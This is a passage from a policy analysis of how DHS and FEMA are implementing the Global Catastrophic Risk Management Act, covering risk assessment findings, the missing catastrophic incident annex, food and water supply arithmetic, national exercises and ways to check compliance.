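The evidence has also aged quickly. The assessment cites a 2023 RAND experiment in which language models misunderstood which pathogen would suit a biological attack and how to obtain it. This was a fair description of the models of 2023, but AI has since progressed much faster than the forecasters in the existential risk tournament predicted, so we shouldn't assume that later models have the same weaknesses.

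The newer Delphi study and recurring panel of AI experts, described in the previous section, are more systematic than the surveys available to the RAND researchers. But they can't replace tests of what AI systems can do or records of the harm they have caused.

The 2024 study recommended developing AI safely, having humans oversee high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, and being able to withdraw any that cause harm. It cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as a step in that direction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

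For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to judge eleven kinds of legal and policy measures in three rounds during January and February 2025. The experts had the most hope for voluntary safety standards and for incentives to find and disclose risks, and the least for mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they became more skeptical about most measures as the study went on. The group was small and answered in the first weeks of a new administration, so its views on political feasibility may not last.

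If prevention is that uncertain, preparing for failure becomes more important, but the assessment contains almost nothing on how to do it. Willis and colleagues suggest no way to reduce the severity of an AI catastrophe, and they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their chapter. If AI causes harm through pandemics, nuclear war and infrastructure failures, the country would need the same medicine, food and backup power as if AI had played no part.

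### The overall trend and the recommendations

Willis and colleagues attribute the changes in risk to four factors: the speed and direction of technological change, the state of international cooperation, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and interactions among the threats. For instance, thawing permafrost could release unfamiliar pathogens, and AI could help someone design a pathogen.

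The researchers could identify the direction of the total risk without estimating its size because the two natural hazards contribute so little over a few decades. The total therefore depends mainly on the threats that people create or worsen. The evidence of rising risk is strongest for nuclear war and pandemics, where the researchers can point to growing arsenals and more frequent outbreaks. Climate change adds little within ten years, and the effect of AI could be small or very large. Congress can reasonably conclude that the risk is rising, but it can't tell whether the increase is 10 percent or tenfold.

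The researchers also placed thirteen scenarios on a chart. One axis shows how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global, and the other the quality of the evidence for managing the risk. The positions are based on judgment, and the axes have no numerical scale. The chart is useful mainly because it divides the six threats into parts. It separates natural pandemics from intentional ones, the local effects of a volcanic eruption from the global ones, and comets from three sizes of asteroid. It also separates AI's effects on existing risks from an artificial general intelligence (a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) whose goals conflict with human ones. For volcanoes, the chart shows that the quality of the evidence for planning evacuations differs from that for planning for famine.

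The study ends with five recommendations for the United States and other countries:

- use comprehensive risk assessments in managing these risks
- expand and coordinate federally funded research, both to reduce uncertainty and to find better ways to manage the risks
- write plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate
- increase international discussion and cooperation
- adapt planning to the uncertainties that no research will resolve

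The recommendations and the chart together suggest that governments should plan now for well-understood dangers, do more research on the others, and work with other countries where the consequences would be global. Officials may treat weak evidence as a reason to wait, especially for AI and engineered pandemics. The last recommendation guards against that by calling for planning even where uncertainty will remain.

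Some preparations would also help whichever threat occurred. A supereruption, a nuclear winter and simultaneous harvest failures would all leave the country short of food, so a planner could work out how to feed people through two years of shortage without knowing which is most likely.

### Whether a report every ten years is enough

The next report to Congress is due in December 2033. Pielke recommends updating the assessment every year or two instead, and adding more topics.

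Ten years between assessments is probably short enough for the natural hazards. The frequency of supereruptions will not change, and although astronomers will find more asteroids, NASA already tracks them continuously. Climate projections improve steadily, but other scientific bodies review them regularly, and DHS could use their work.

The interval between reports is much too long for nuclear war and AI. Willis and colleagues note that the nuclear risk can change rapidly because it depends on human decisions. They listed the end of New START's extension among the dangers of the coming decade, and it came almost eight years before the next report is due. Their literature searches on AI ended in September 2023, so if DHS does nothing before the next report, Congress will go more than ten years without a new official review of the evidence. Pandemics are an intermediate case because the natural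 risk changes slowly, but the risk from engineered pathogens depends on biotechnology and AI.

A full assessment every year would be impractical because this one took more than a year. A short update every two years on nuclear war, pandemics and AI would cost far less, and it could focus on whether new developments had changed the earlier conclusions.

DHS could report earlier without a new law, since the Act doesn't forbid it. The Secretary could ask experts at each required consultation which findings no longer hold, and send their answers to the four committees.

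## Writing the plan for the civilian population

Section 7305 requires the most practical work in the Act, a strategy for keeping people in the United States alive and safe after a catastrophe. DHS and FEMA had roughly this kind of plan in the 2000s, but FEMA later replaced it with more general ones. The food and water FEMA had ready in June 2026 would last ten million people less than half a day, and there is no public sign of a new annex explaining how to do better.

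### What the strategy must cover

To serve its four aims (basic needs, coordination, personal readiness and help from allies), the strategy must describe six things under the U.S. Code:

- what the federal government should do to meet basic needs
- how it should work with state, local and tribal governments, the National Guard, police, first responders and charities to increase the resources available
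- how it should make individuals more resilient, through alerts when a threat rises, a larger domestic supply of critical goods, and information campaigns
- what agreements it should seek with allies
- how the strategy would work if critical infrastructure were out of action "for an extended period of time"
- which legal authorities the government should "implicate", presumably meaning invoke

Congress did not specify how many people the government should be able to feed, for how long, or on what ration. DHS could comply with the law by planning to feed one city for a week or a third of the country for a year. The planners therefore have to choose the scale themselves, and this is probably the most important decision in the annex.

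The section explicitly mentions larger supplies only under individual resilience, an odd place for what may be its most useful measure. The wording, "efforts to enhance domestic supply and availability of critical goods and basic necessities", is broad enough to cover national reserves, but because of its placement, a hurried planner could think it only means advising households to stock up.

### What planners can no longer count on

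Congress also told the planners to make five assumptions. The table compares them with what ordinary disaster planning relies on, drawn mostly from the response and recovery plan FEMA published in March 2023.

| Planners must assume that | Ordinary planning relies on |
|---|---|
| Multiple levels of critical infrastructure are out of action | Private owners who repair their own infrastructure and sell goods and equipment to the government |
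| The sectors affected may include transportation, communications, energy, health care and water | Roads, fuel and hospitals that work at least in part, and mobile phones for warning the public |
| State, local, tribal and territorial governments have suffered equally or barely function | States that ask for help and manage the response |
| The emergency exceeds what state, local and tribal governments can do under the Stafford Act and similar laws | Help from other states under a mutual aid compact |
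| The military is fighting a war or otherwise cannot help much | Military transport, medical care and logistics |

The fourth assumption changes the least. FEMA already assumes in its ordinary plan that mutual aid will run short.

Planning for a state government that can no longer act requires the most change. Federal help normally starts with a request from a state, and state officials then decide where it goes. If the governor's office cannot be reached, FEMA has to learn what people need, choose who gets supplies first and hand them out, work it usually leaves to others. The 2023 plan allows direct federal action where the law permits it, so the annex would have to identify those laws and specify who decides that a state can no longer act for itself.

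The wording lets planners avoid this by assuming that state governments are "equally affected" rather than inoperable. A damaged government can still send a request, so a team that made the milder assumption could keep most of the ordinary plan.

The assumption is also in tension with the instruction to work with states, the National Guard and first responders to increase resources. The best way to reconcile them is probably to plan for some organizations to fail while others keep working. A fire station, a county sheriff and a food bank may still be operating when the state emergency office is not, and FEMA would need a way to find and supply them directly.

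Congress listed the National Guard among the state partners, so planners might count on it while assuming that the rest of the military is busy. But in a major war, the President could call Guard units into federal service, and a strategy that depended on them would then fail in the situation Congress described.

Communications are especially important because the public depends on them for warnings. FEMA notes in the 2023 plan that public warnings now go overwhelmingly to personal mobile devices and that a loss of power or internet access would seriously weaken them. Its fallback includes private broadcast stations, which people could hear on car or home radios. If planners assume that communications will fail, they have to send out most public information beforehand.

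### The plans to be supplemented

In 2015, FEMA's *Federal Interagency Operational Plans* described five plans, one each for prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. The response and recovery plans were later merged, leaving four plans, so DHS must now write four annexes.

Roller, writing as chief of FEMA's national planning branch, reported that FEMA's response and recovery directorates led the merger with a team from nearly 30 other departments and agencies. The team worked for almost three years and cut nearly 470 pages of redundant text. It had therefore done most of its work before Congress passed the Act, which is a fair excuse for the missing annex in the March 2023 edition. The merger is also a rough guide to how long a civilian strategy might take. At the same pace, a team that started in early 2023 would have finished around the start of 2026.

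FEMA already has incident annexes for two kinds of catastrophe that Congress had in mind, biological and nuclear, and Roller expected new editions of both in 2023. FEMA also has an operating concept for space weather that covers the solar storms the 2024 assessment left out. But Roller noted that the hazard annexes drew only on the response plan, with no clear links to prevention, protection, mitigation or recovery.

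FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025) comes closest to the plan Congress ordered. It covers outages of more than 72 hours that affect millions of people in several states and threaten water, communications and transportation. Utilities restore the power, with federal help through the Department of Energy, while FEMA coordinates efforts to keep people alive. The annex fits the Act's first two assumptions well but not the third, because it is for situations in which states ask for federal assistance.

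The past outages FEMA describes were either widespread or long, but seldom both. The 2003 blackout cut power to more than 50 million people for up to four days. Hurricane Sandy cut power to over 8.5 million customers in 2012, and utilities restored it to 99 percent of them within two weeks. After Hurricane Katrina, restoring full power in Louisiana took about six weeks, but neighboring states had power again within two. In each case, FEMA could bring in help from places that still had power.

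It is doubtful that FEMA has planned for anything worse. *Long-Term Power Outage*, by Secure the Grid, a group that campaigns for a stronger electric grid, quotes FEMA as telling a symposium in May 2018 that its planning had no contingencies for "very long term or extremely wide spread power outages". FEMA said this a year after issuing an earlier edition of the power outage annex (2017). The 2025 edition may go further, but it still defines a long-term outage as one lasting three days or more.

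### The earlier catastrophic annex

DHS issued a Catastrophic Incident Annex in December 2004 as part of the National Response Plan, the government's main disaster plan at the time. The annex set out the strategy, and the Catastrophic Incident Supplement, which FEMA drafted in April 2005, contained the details, including which supplies and teams to send and when.

Hurricane Katrina struck that August and killed more than 1,600 people. FEMA revised the annex in May 2006 and finished the supplement in September. In October, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which ordered FEMA to revise the annex and to finalize and release the supplement. FEMA replaced the National Response Plan with a new framework in January 2008 and reissued the annex to match it that November.

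FEMA's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) was in some ways bolder than the plan in use today. Agencies were to send supplies and teams before states asked for them, and FEMA could speed up or temporarily suspend the usual procedure for requests. If a state could not set up its own command, the federal government could set one up and run it until the state recovered. FEMA also expected to act without knowing clearly what was happening for the first 24 to 48 hours or longer.

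The older annex would still not have met the requirements of section 7305. Supplies that agencies sent on their own initiative would wait at a staging area until state or local commanders requested them. FEMA expected the Department of Defense to help with aviation, communications, medical treatment, evacuation, decontamination and logistics. It warned that several catastrophes at once could make the federal response smaller and slower, but it planned for tens to hundreds of thousands of casualties and displaced people, far fewer than a global catastrophe could produce.

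Congress seems to have had this document in mind in 2022. Section 7305 is titled "Enhanced catastrophic incident annex" in the U.S. Code, and the Act's definition of a catastrophic incident repeats much of FEMA's 2008 definition, including its reference to "national morale". The Act's definition was added to the bill in August 2022, when the sponsors' committee said agencies had helped with the drafting, so someone who knew the old annex may have suggested reviving it in a stronger form.

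By then FEMA had been trying to replace the annex for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed FEMA's compliance with the 2006 law in *National Preparedness* (2013). FEMA officials told GAO they would not revise the annex again or update the supplement, which still matched the abandoned National Response Plan. They intended to replace both with national and regional plans for all hazards. The main replacement was the draft response plan that later became half of today's combined plan.

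GAO compared the supplement with that draft:

| | Supplement, 2006 | Draft response plan, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Catastrophic incidents only | All hazards, including catastrophes |
| Response tasks | 152, each with a start time and a responsible agency | 1,216, mostly without exact start times |
| Transportation schedule | 46 teams and types of supplies, with hours to deployment | None |
| Teams and other resources listed | 85 teams | 251 teams and other resources |
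| Results of risk assessments | Not included | Included |

FEMA's draft plan covered far more than the supplement but left out much of the timing. The supplement, for example, gave DHS 30 minutes after the Secretary declared a nuclear catastrophe to activate a Coast Guard force that would send three hazardous materials teams. The draft generally specified only the phase in which a task belonged. Deadlines are especially useful when communications fail, because agencies can begin work without waiting for instructions.

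GAO did not decide whether FEMA had fully complied with the law, and it did not judge the quality of either plan. FEMA officials told GAO that they would update, develop or rescind all the incident annexes by fiscal year 2017. In December 2018, FEMA's *National Preparedness Resource Library* still listed the old catastrophic annex.

The 2006 law also required FEMA to report each year on the resources needed to respond to a catastrophe, which would have been a good starting point for the new strategy. FEMA issued no reports for fiscal years 2007 through 2011. The first, issued in August 2012, lacked the estimates Congress had asked for. The U.S. Code still requires the report every year, including the cost of FEMA's responsibilities under the old annex and supplement.

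### Feeding ten million people for thirty days

Suppose ten million people lose electricity and piped water for thirty days, and each gets 3 liters of water and two meals a day. The 2003 blackout cut power to five times as many people, and parts of Louisiana waited longer than thirty days for service to return after Katrina. The ration is austere, since 3 liters leaves almost no water for cooking or washing.

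HSToday's *FEMA, NOAA Outline Hurricane Season Readiness and Response Plans* (2026) reports that FEMA has more than 7 million meals and 3 million liters of water ready for quick deployment.

| | Water | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Need per day | 30 million liters | 20 million |
| Need for 30 days | 900 million liters | 600 million |
| FEMA's stock | 3 million liters | 7 million |
| How long the stock would last | 2.4 hours | 8.4 hours |
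| Share of the 30-day need | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The result does not depend much on the ration. Even with an unrealistically low ration of one liter of water and one meal a day, the water would last about seven hours and the meals about seventeen hours.

Delivery is at least as hard. Thirty million liters of water weigh 30,000 metric tons, which is 1,500 truckloads a day if each truck carries 20 tons. Meals weighing half a kilogram each would add another 500 truckloads. FEMA (2026) reports that in June 2026 it had about 5,700 trained people available to leave at once for a 30-day deployment, or one for every 1,750 people in this example.

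These needs are hard to compare with what the government could deliver. The Congressional Research Service's *Deployable Federal Assets Supporting Domestic Disaster Response Operations* concluded that the largest disaster the federal government is prepared to handle with all its capabilities is "largely unknown". A strategy that didn't estimate that maximum size would be of limited use, however well it explained who coordinates with whom.

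Puerto Rico in 2017 gives some idea of what happens when stocks are small and delivery is difficult. PropertyCasualty360 (2018), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that FEMA's warehouse on the island held about 250,000 meals and 718,370 liters of water that year. After Hurricane Irma hit the US Virgin Islands, FEMA sent them 61 percent of the meals, 90 percent of the water and all of the warehouse's tarps and cots. Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico days later and left 3.7 million people without electricity. The remaining stock came to one meal for every 38 of those people and about four teaspoons of water each.

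FEMA then flew in food and water, the longest such mission in its history. Sending the supplies to the Virgin Islands was reasonable, since people there needed them immediately. Even the full warehouse would have provided only one meal for every 15 people. The more serious problem was that one stock had to serve two disasters. In a global catastrophe, many places would need the same supplies at once.

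FEMA intends its stock to last until suppliers, charities and reopened shops can take over, not to feed a region for a month. In fiscal year 2025 it had 106 advance contracts, including some for bottled water and shelf-stable meals, so that it could order more without starting a new purchasing process. This is sensible in an ordinary hurricane, because most of the country still works and storing hundreds of millions of meals for a rare event would be expensive.

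Under the Act's assumptions, the arrangement fails at almost every step. No state asks for the supplies or tells FEMA where to send them. The bottling plants may have no power, and the trucks may have no fuel. If supplies do arrive, the state workers and soldiers who would normally hand them out are missing. A better contract or a larger warehouse would fix only one of these problems.

### What would close the gap

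Water is the first priority, and most of it should come from local sources rather than bottles. FEMA would need 300 times its present stock of bottled water to cover the whole thirty days. Keeping local waterworks running would avoid most of the transport that bottled water requires, but utilities would need to have backup generators, on-site fuel and spare treatment chemicals in place before the disaster. Where piped water fails anyway, people could treat local water with filters or purification tablets, which weigh far less than bottled water.

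FEMA would need about 86 times its present stock of meals. Buying that many prepared meals and replacing them as they expire would be costly. Bulk staples such as rice, beans and flour would probably be cheaper to keep, though people need fuel and clean water to cook them. Planners could also arrange in advance to buy food already stored in commercial warehouses near a disaster. A thirty-day reserve would not solve the separate problem of harvests failing for years.

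Evacuating people may sometimes be easier than bringing in 2,000 truckloads every day. FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) already covers federal help with evacuations, but it too describes states asking for that help. Evacuees also need somewhere to go, so evacuation could work well after a regional grid failure but hardly at all after a nuclear war.

The cheapest improvement would be to restore what FEMA lost with the old supplement. Agencies could agree on a schedule of shipments that starts automatically if, for instance, FEMA cannot reach a state government within a fixed number of hours. The federal government could also choose distribution sites with local organizations in advance, so that drivers would know where to go if the phone network failed. These steps would cost little besides staff time, but they would not reduce the shortage of supplies.

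Much of this work has to happen years before a catastrophe, which helps explain why Congress wanted an annex in every operational plan. Generators at waterworks fit in the mitigation plan and guarding food depots fits in the protection plan, but it is less clear what the prevention plan would contain. DHS might reasonably write the full strategy for one plan and attach shorter versions to the other plans. The Secretary would still need other agencies, Congress or the utilities to provide much of the equipment.

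Help from allies is the least developed part. According to FEMA's 2023 plan, the State Department, FEMA and USAID jointly lead the system for receiving foreign aid after a major disaster. DHS would have to reassign USAID's role because that agency is nearly gone. Agreements with allies could be valuable after a disaster confined to the United States, but allies might have nothing to spare after a global one, so planners should not count on the same foreign supplies in both cases.

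### Household readiness and "non-reliance"

Congress told the planners to promote "personal and local readiness and non-reliance on government relief" in times of heightened tension and after catastrophes. There is a strong practical case for this, although it sounds harsh beside the duty to provide for basic needs. Food already in a kitchen doesn't depend on trucks, fuel, phone networks or state officials, so it is one of the few resources that would still be available under all five assumptions.

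If half of the ten million people had two weeks of food and water at home, those supplies would cover 23 percent of the thirty-day need, leaving 690 million liters of water and 460 million meals. The time gained may matter more than the total, because FEMA would have to supply only half as many people during the first two weeks, when it knew the least and had the fewest trucks in place. Prepared households would also leave more for people who had nothing.

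FEMA already encourages this for hurricanes, and in a June 2026 bulletin its acting head said that Americans "need to be ready for this too" (FEMA, 2026). The Act goes further and calls for alerts when a threat rises. These could backfire if millions of people rushed to the same shops, so FEMA would do better to encourage gradual buying in quiet years and use alerts mainly for instructions such as filling containers with tap water.

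But many households cannot prepare for even two weeks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *It's Hurricane Season. How Will FEMA Show up This Year?* (2026) points out that many people lack the means to prepare for and recover from a single major hurricane. Supplies take money and storage space, and a flood or fire can destroy them along with the home. Some needs, such as dialysis or refrigerated medicine, are also hard to meet by stocking up.

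People without supplies may also have trouble collecting them. GAO, citing disaster service providers and published research, reports that mothers with young children need transportation that can fit strollers and car seats to obtain supplies, and child care to be able to seek help. A plan that relied on a few large distribution sites would miss many of these mothers. Free supplies for poor households and deliveries to people who can't travel would make self-reliance more realistic, but both are forms of government relief.

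Under the Act, DHS cannot treat readiness as a substitute for relief, because providing for basic needs is a separate aim and comes first. The same caution applies to state readiness. In autumn 2026 FEMA's Administrator issued a memorandum on emergency management and told states to prepare to handle disasters on their own, according to Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* (2026). *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) described the memorandum as essentially redefining emergency management. Better-prepared states would be useful in most disasters, but the Act requires planners to start from the possibility that the states cannot cope, so leaving more to them cannot take the place of the annex.

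### Whether the annex exists

DHS and FEMA had probably not adopted the catastrophic incident annex by March 2025. A list from that time by FEMA's national planning branch, the annex's likely author, contains the five incident annexes, the evacuation annex and the space weather concept, but not this one. No later public document shows that FEMA has added it.

The annex could be restricted, because Congress removed the requirement to publish the strategy. But FEMA names some of its sensitive plans while withholding their contents. Its public list includes the prevention plan and an annex on protecting key leaders, each with a note on how officials can request a copy. A finished civilian annex would probably be listed too. An unfinished draft might not be, so the list is weaker evidence of whether anyone has started writing one.

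FEMA has been able to write annexes since the Act passed, issuing the new power outage annex in January 2025 and the evacuation annex that April. Officials may have decided that these and the combined plan already do what Congress wanted, as they did with the 2006 law. That argument would be harder to defend now because Congress has specified the assumptions, and in the combined plan FEMA treats coordination with the armed forces as necessary and builds the response around requests from states.

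The review of the combined plan, due in 2027, is the obvious opportunity to add the annex, which would start the one-year period for holding the national exercise.

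## Testing the plan, reporting to Congress and checking compliance

Once FEMA has added the annex, it must test the strategy in an exercise, and DHS must send Congress recommendations and a final report. FEMA held a large national exercise in 2024 and began another in 2026, but the strategy apparently doesn't exist yet, so neither could test it. Outsiders can't easily check what DHS has done, partly because another part of the same defense law exempts the Act's main report from online publication.

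### How a missing annex stops the later deadlines

The exercise under section 7306 must "test and enhance the operationalization of the strategy", that is, show whether agencies can carry it out. The final report under section 7308 must include an after-action report on the exercise and describe how DHS and FEMA developed and updated the strategy.

The table shows what would happen if FEMA added the annex on 1 July 2027, during the next review of its response and recovery plan.

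| Step | What starts the clock | If FEMA adds the annex on 1 July 2027 | If FEMA never adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex | Nothing | 1 July 2027 | Still required, with no date |
| Exercise | Adding the annex | Due by 1 July 2028 | Never due |
| Final report | Holding the exercise | Due by 1 July 2029 at the latest | Never due |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Required, with no date | Still required, with no date |

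On this schedule, Congress might not learn how well the strategy worked until six and a half years after it passed the Act.

The one-year period for holding the exercise could start even later, because Congress ordered an annex in each operational plan but tied the exercise to "the annex", in the singular. DHS could add an annex to the response and recovery plan and argue that the year begins only when the other plans have theirs. A late exercise would also delay the final report, and canceling the exercise would remove the report's deadline.

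The Secretary can recommend preparations and new legal authorities to Congress without waiting for the final report. DHS has already given Congress a similar document. According to GAO, FEMA drafted an investment strategy in December 2023 that identified the resources needed to address six of 24 gaps in national preparedness, and congressional committees received it in 2024. A 2018 law required that document, and it doesn't concern the Act's strategy, so it doesn't satisfy section 7307, but DHS could reuse much of it.

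The Act requires the risk report to be repeated every ten years, but it requires only one exercise to test the strategy. If FEMA held that exercise in 2028, the Act would not require another, no matter how much the strategy or the threats changed.

### How national level exercises work

The best-known federal disaster exercises are the national level exercises, which FEMA runs every two years. Each consists of many activities and ends in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants from federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and charities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The series began in 2000 with simulated terrorist attacks using weapons of mass destruction. It now alternates between attacks and natural disasters.

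The Act makes the FEMA Administrator responsible for testing the strategy through exercises, but the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group in the White House, sets the priorities for such exercises. FEMA's *Principals' Exercise Priorities* describes the priorities for 2023 to 2026, which include climate resilience. The committee will presumably need to set new ones for 2027, which would be a good time to include the Act's strategy.

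The one-year deadline is also hard to fit into the two-year exercise cycle. If FEMA added the annex in July 2027, it would have to test the strategy by July 2028. The 2026 exercise might be over before the annex was ready, and if the next exercise also ran into a second year, its final, full-scale stage would come after the deadline.

Section 7306 requires only an exercise within the national exercise program, not a national level exercise. The U.S. Code defines the program broadly as activities that test the national preparedness goal and related plans, so a one-day discussion among officials in Washington might be enough. A discussion would be much easier to arrange within a year and could settle who takes charge when a state government stops working, but it couldn't show whether drivers would find the distribution sites.

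Congress also didn't say what would count as passing the exercise. FEMA has some usable measures from its 2019 national risk assessment, which used nine catastrophic scenarios and 22 targets. GAO reported that the targets include how quickly agencies can deliver life-sustaining supplies and restore water service. FEMA also recognized that it would "almost certainly" be handling other disasters when a catastrophe struck. An exercise that applied those targets under the Act's harsher assumptions would give Congress results it could compare over time.

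### Whether the 2024 or 2026 exercise could count

The 2024 exercise simulated a large hurricane in Hawaii. Damage to Honolulu Harbor disrupted supplies, and cyberattacks in Guam made the disruption worse. FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2024* lists four objectives: the effects of climate change on national security, information sharing, response and stabilization, and longer-term recovery.

The 2026 exercise began in April and will continue into 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organization helps carry out cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. Participants include Colorado, its regional FEMA office, other federal agencies and the trade association for investor-owned electric utilities. The Congressional Research Service lists objectives such as promoting good cybersecurity, coordinating federal agencies, managing resources and informing the public.

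Each exercise covers part of what Congress wanted. The 2026 scenario is closer to the Act's assumption that critical infrastructure has failed, while the 2024 scenario, in which islands are cut off from their main port, seems closer to the problem of keeping people supplied. FEMA and the Congressional Research Service describe the exercises without mentioning a state government that has stopped working or a military too busy to help. The organizers may have included such conditions without announcing them, but the conditions are too important to the Act's strategy to assume that they did.

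FEMA already had reason to test the first of these conditions. The U.S. Code's *Training and exercises* requires the national exercise program to simulate, as far as practicable, the partial or complete incapacitation of a state, local or tribal government. Congress added that requirement in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Organizers could meet it easily by telling the state emergency office to stop answering calls an hour into the exercise, then timing how long FEMA takes to send supplies without a request.

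Even with a harsher scenario, the 2024 exercise wouldn't have counted under section 7306, because the law requires a test of the strategy in the annex. The 2026 exercise won't count either unless FEMA has a strategy ready before it ends. FEMA could reasonably argue that a finished draft is enough, since "not later than 1 year after" sets a deadline for the exercise but no earliest date. Testing a draft would also let planners correct mistakes before adopting it. But there is no public sign that FEMA has a draft, and adding a major new test to an exercise already under way would be difficult.

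Real disasters can also prevent exercises. FEMA canceled most of the 2020 exercise because it was busy with COVID-19. If a catastrophe forced FEMA to cancel the Act's exercise, it wouldn't have to report to Congress within a year, even though the response would have tested it more severely than a simulation.

### What happens to the lessons

An exercise is useful only if someone fixes the problems it reveals. In May 2020, GAO reported that FEMA headquarters had no formal system for tracking the lessons and corrective actions that its regional offices sent it. Staff used Excel files, and regional officials generally couldn't see what headquarters was doing about problems they had reported. FEMA had adopted a Defense Department database after GAO recommended better tracking in 2016, but had stopped using it by July 2019 because, officials said, it wasn't user-friendly.

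FEMA was also behind on the reviews themselves. By January 2020 it had completed them for 29 percent of the disasters since January 2017. Reviews for another 43 percent were pending or in progress, and for the remaining 27 percent FEMA either hadn't completed a review or didn't know its status.

The Congressional Research Service cites the tracking problem as a weakness of national level exercises, but GAO's finding came from studying reviews of real disasters. It is therefore weaker evidence about exercises than the summary by the Congressional Research Service suggests. The finding is still relevant, because the U.S. Code requires FEMA to have a single program that analyzes both exercises and real events and tracks the corrections.

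DHS agreed with GAO's recommendations. In January 2022 FEMA issued guidance on which reviews to do first, how long they should take and when to share them. That June it launched the Issue Resolution System, a database for tracking problems and their solutions. GAO has closed all four of its recommendations as implemented, though it noted that the database should work "if fully utilized". FEMA describes the database as the system of record for major declared disasters, so lessons from the Act's exercise might not go into it. FEMA has already abandoned one tracking system, so it should also have to show that staff use this one.

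The public can't check whether FEMA corrected the problems found in its national level exercises, because reports on the results are not public. For 2024, FEMA planned a national after-action report and an improvement plan. Some secrecy may be justified because a list of weaknesses in the power grid could help an attacker, but it also keeps the findings from local officials who could act on them. FEMA did publish its review of the 2017 hurricane season, and New York City officials told GAO that the review had helped them prepare for delays in federal aid, for example by providing disaster housing themselves.

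The Act would partly solve this problem, because section 7308 requires DHS to send the after-action report to Congress within a year. By comparison, states have 90 days to submit after-action reports on exercises funded by FEMA's Homeland Security Grant Program.

### How an outsider can check compliance

The first place to look for a report to Congress is GovInfo, the Government Publishing Office's website. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, passed in the same defense law as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires agencies to submit electronic copies of many such reports for publication there. GovInfo's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2024) explains how to search them by agency, committee or law and how to download a table of reports submitted on time and those submitted late.

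This works poorly for the risk report. The reporting law, printed in the U.S. Code under *Duties, responsibilities, authority, and reports*, has a "national security exception" for any report that must go to certain committees, including the House and Senate Armed Services committees. Those are two of the four committees that receive the risk report, so DHS doesn't have to submit it for publication even if it contains no secrets.

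The Congressional Record is also an incomplete source for checking whether DHS submitted the risk report. It lists reports that agencies submit to the House or Senate but not those they send directly to committees (Young and Halpern 2023, *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance*). An entry would prove that DHS had submitted the report, but a missing entry is weak evidence that it hadn't, because DHS could have complied without the report appearing in the Record or on GovInfo.

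The final report should be easier to find because it must go to Congress as a whole. The Record should list it and GovInfo should publish it, although DHS could withhold classified or otherwise exempt material. If the report is missing, GovInfo's table probably won't show that. The law requires a list of unsubmitted reports only "to the extent practicable", and GovInfo says the table covers reports that agencies have submitted. The final report also has no due date until FEMA holds the exercise.

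FEMA publishes some reports through GovInfo, including the *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024). That report covers domestic preparedness and refers readers elsewhere for international threats, so it can't substitute for the Act's risk report.

Congressional hearings can produce clearer answers. A member could ask the Secretary to say under oath whether the report exists and when the annex will be ready. A direct answer would be strong evidence. If nobody asks, the transcript shows only that the subject didn't come up. Committee records can help narrow the search. For example, *House Report 116-720* (2021), published at the end of a two-year Congress, has appendices listing executive communications, witnesses and printed hearings. The equivalent reports for 2023 and 2024 cover the period when the risk report was due.

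GAO can go further because it can interview officials and examine agency records. For its 2020 report, it analyzed five years of preparedness data and visited five states. A review of the Act's implementation could establish whether DHS had started the annex, which officials it had consulted and why the work was late. But GAO usually needs a request from Congress, and it can only recommend changes. It may also avoid deciding whether DHS complied with the Act. In 2013, it declined to decide whether FEMA had fully complied with the 2006 law.

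Anyone can request records from DHS under the Freedom of Information Act. Mabee (2019), in *FOIA with DHS Reveals Congressional Frustration on EMP / GMD*, described requesting the department's correspondence about electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, both of which can damage power grids. The most useful record to request would be the letter that accompanied the risk report to the committees. The letter should be short and unclassified even if the report is secret. Requests for the names of the federal partners' designees and the dates of expert consultations would help show whether two other duties were met.

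A reply that DHS has no such letter would be much better evidence than an unsuccessful web search, though DHS could give the same reply after a poor search. DHS can withhold classified records and many internal drafts, so a request may not reveal how far the annex has progressed. Congress isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but committee staff can say voluntarily whether they received the report.

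### Compliance as of December 2026

In the table, "no public evidence" means that published sources don't show that DHS or FEMA has done the work. The agencies may have done it without publishing anything. The lack of evidence means more for the annex than for the risk report, because FEMA normally lists even its restricted plans, while DHS can legally send the report to the committees without public notice.

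| Duty | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk (7303) | Done late | RAND's study came out in October 2024, ten months after the report that had to be based on the assessment was due |
| Involve senior designees of the federal partners (7303) | No public evidence | RAND thanked staff from one listed department, but that doesn't show whom DHS involved |
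| Send the first risk report to four committees (7304) | No public evidence | Any report that used RAND's finished study was late |
| Cover the nine required matters (7304) | Partly done | RAND's study fully covers four and partly covers two; DHS may have supplied the rest |
| Consult regularly with experts (7304) | No public evidence | RAND reviewed published research, but DHS may have held its own consultations |
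| Share what the experts said with the federal partners (7304) | No public evidence | DHS would not normally publish such exchanges |
| Add an annex to each operational plan (7305) | No public evidence | FEMA's public list of annexes from March 2025 did not include one |
| Test the strategy in an exercise (7306) | No public evidence | Not yet due if there is no annex |
| Send recommendations to Congress (7307) | No public evidence | No deadline; FEMA's investment strategy answers a different law |
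| Report on the strategy and the exercise (7308) | No public evidence | Not yet due if there has been no exercise |

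## Staff, money and authority to carry out the Act

DHS and FEMA probably already have the money and legal authority to write and test the civilian strategy. But they are short of experienced staff, and no office has been publicly named to lead the work. Since January 2025 the administration has been shifting responsibility for disasters to the states, but the Act requires planners to assume that state governments may barely function.

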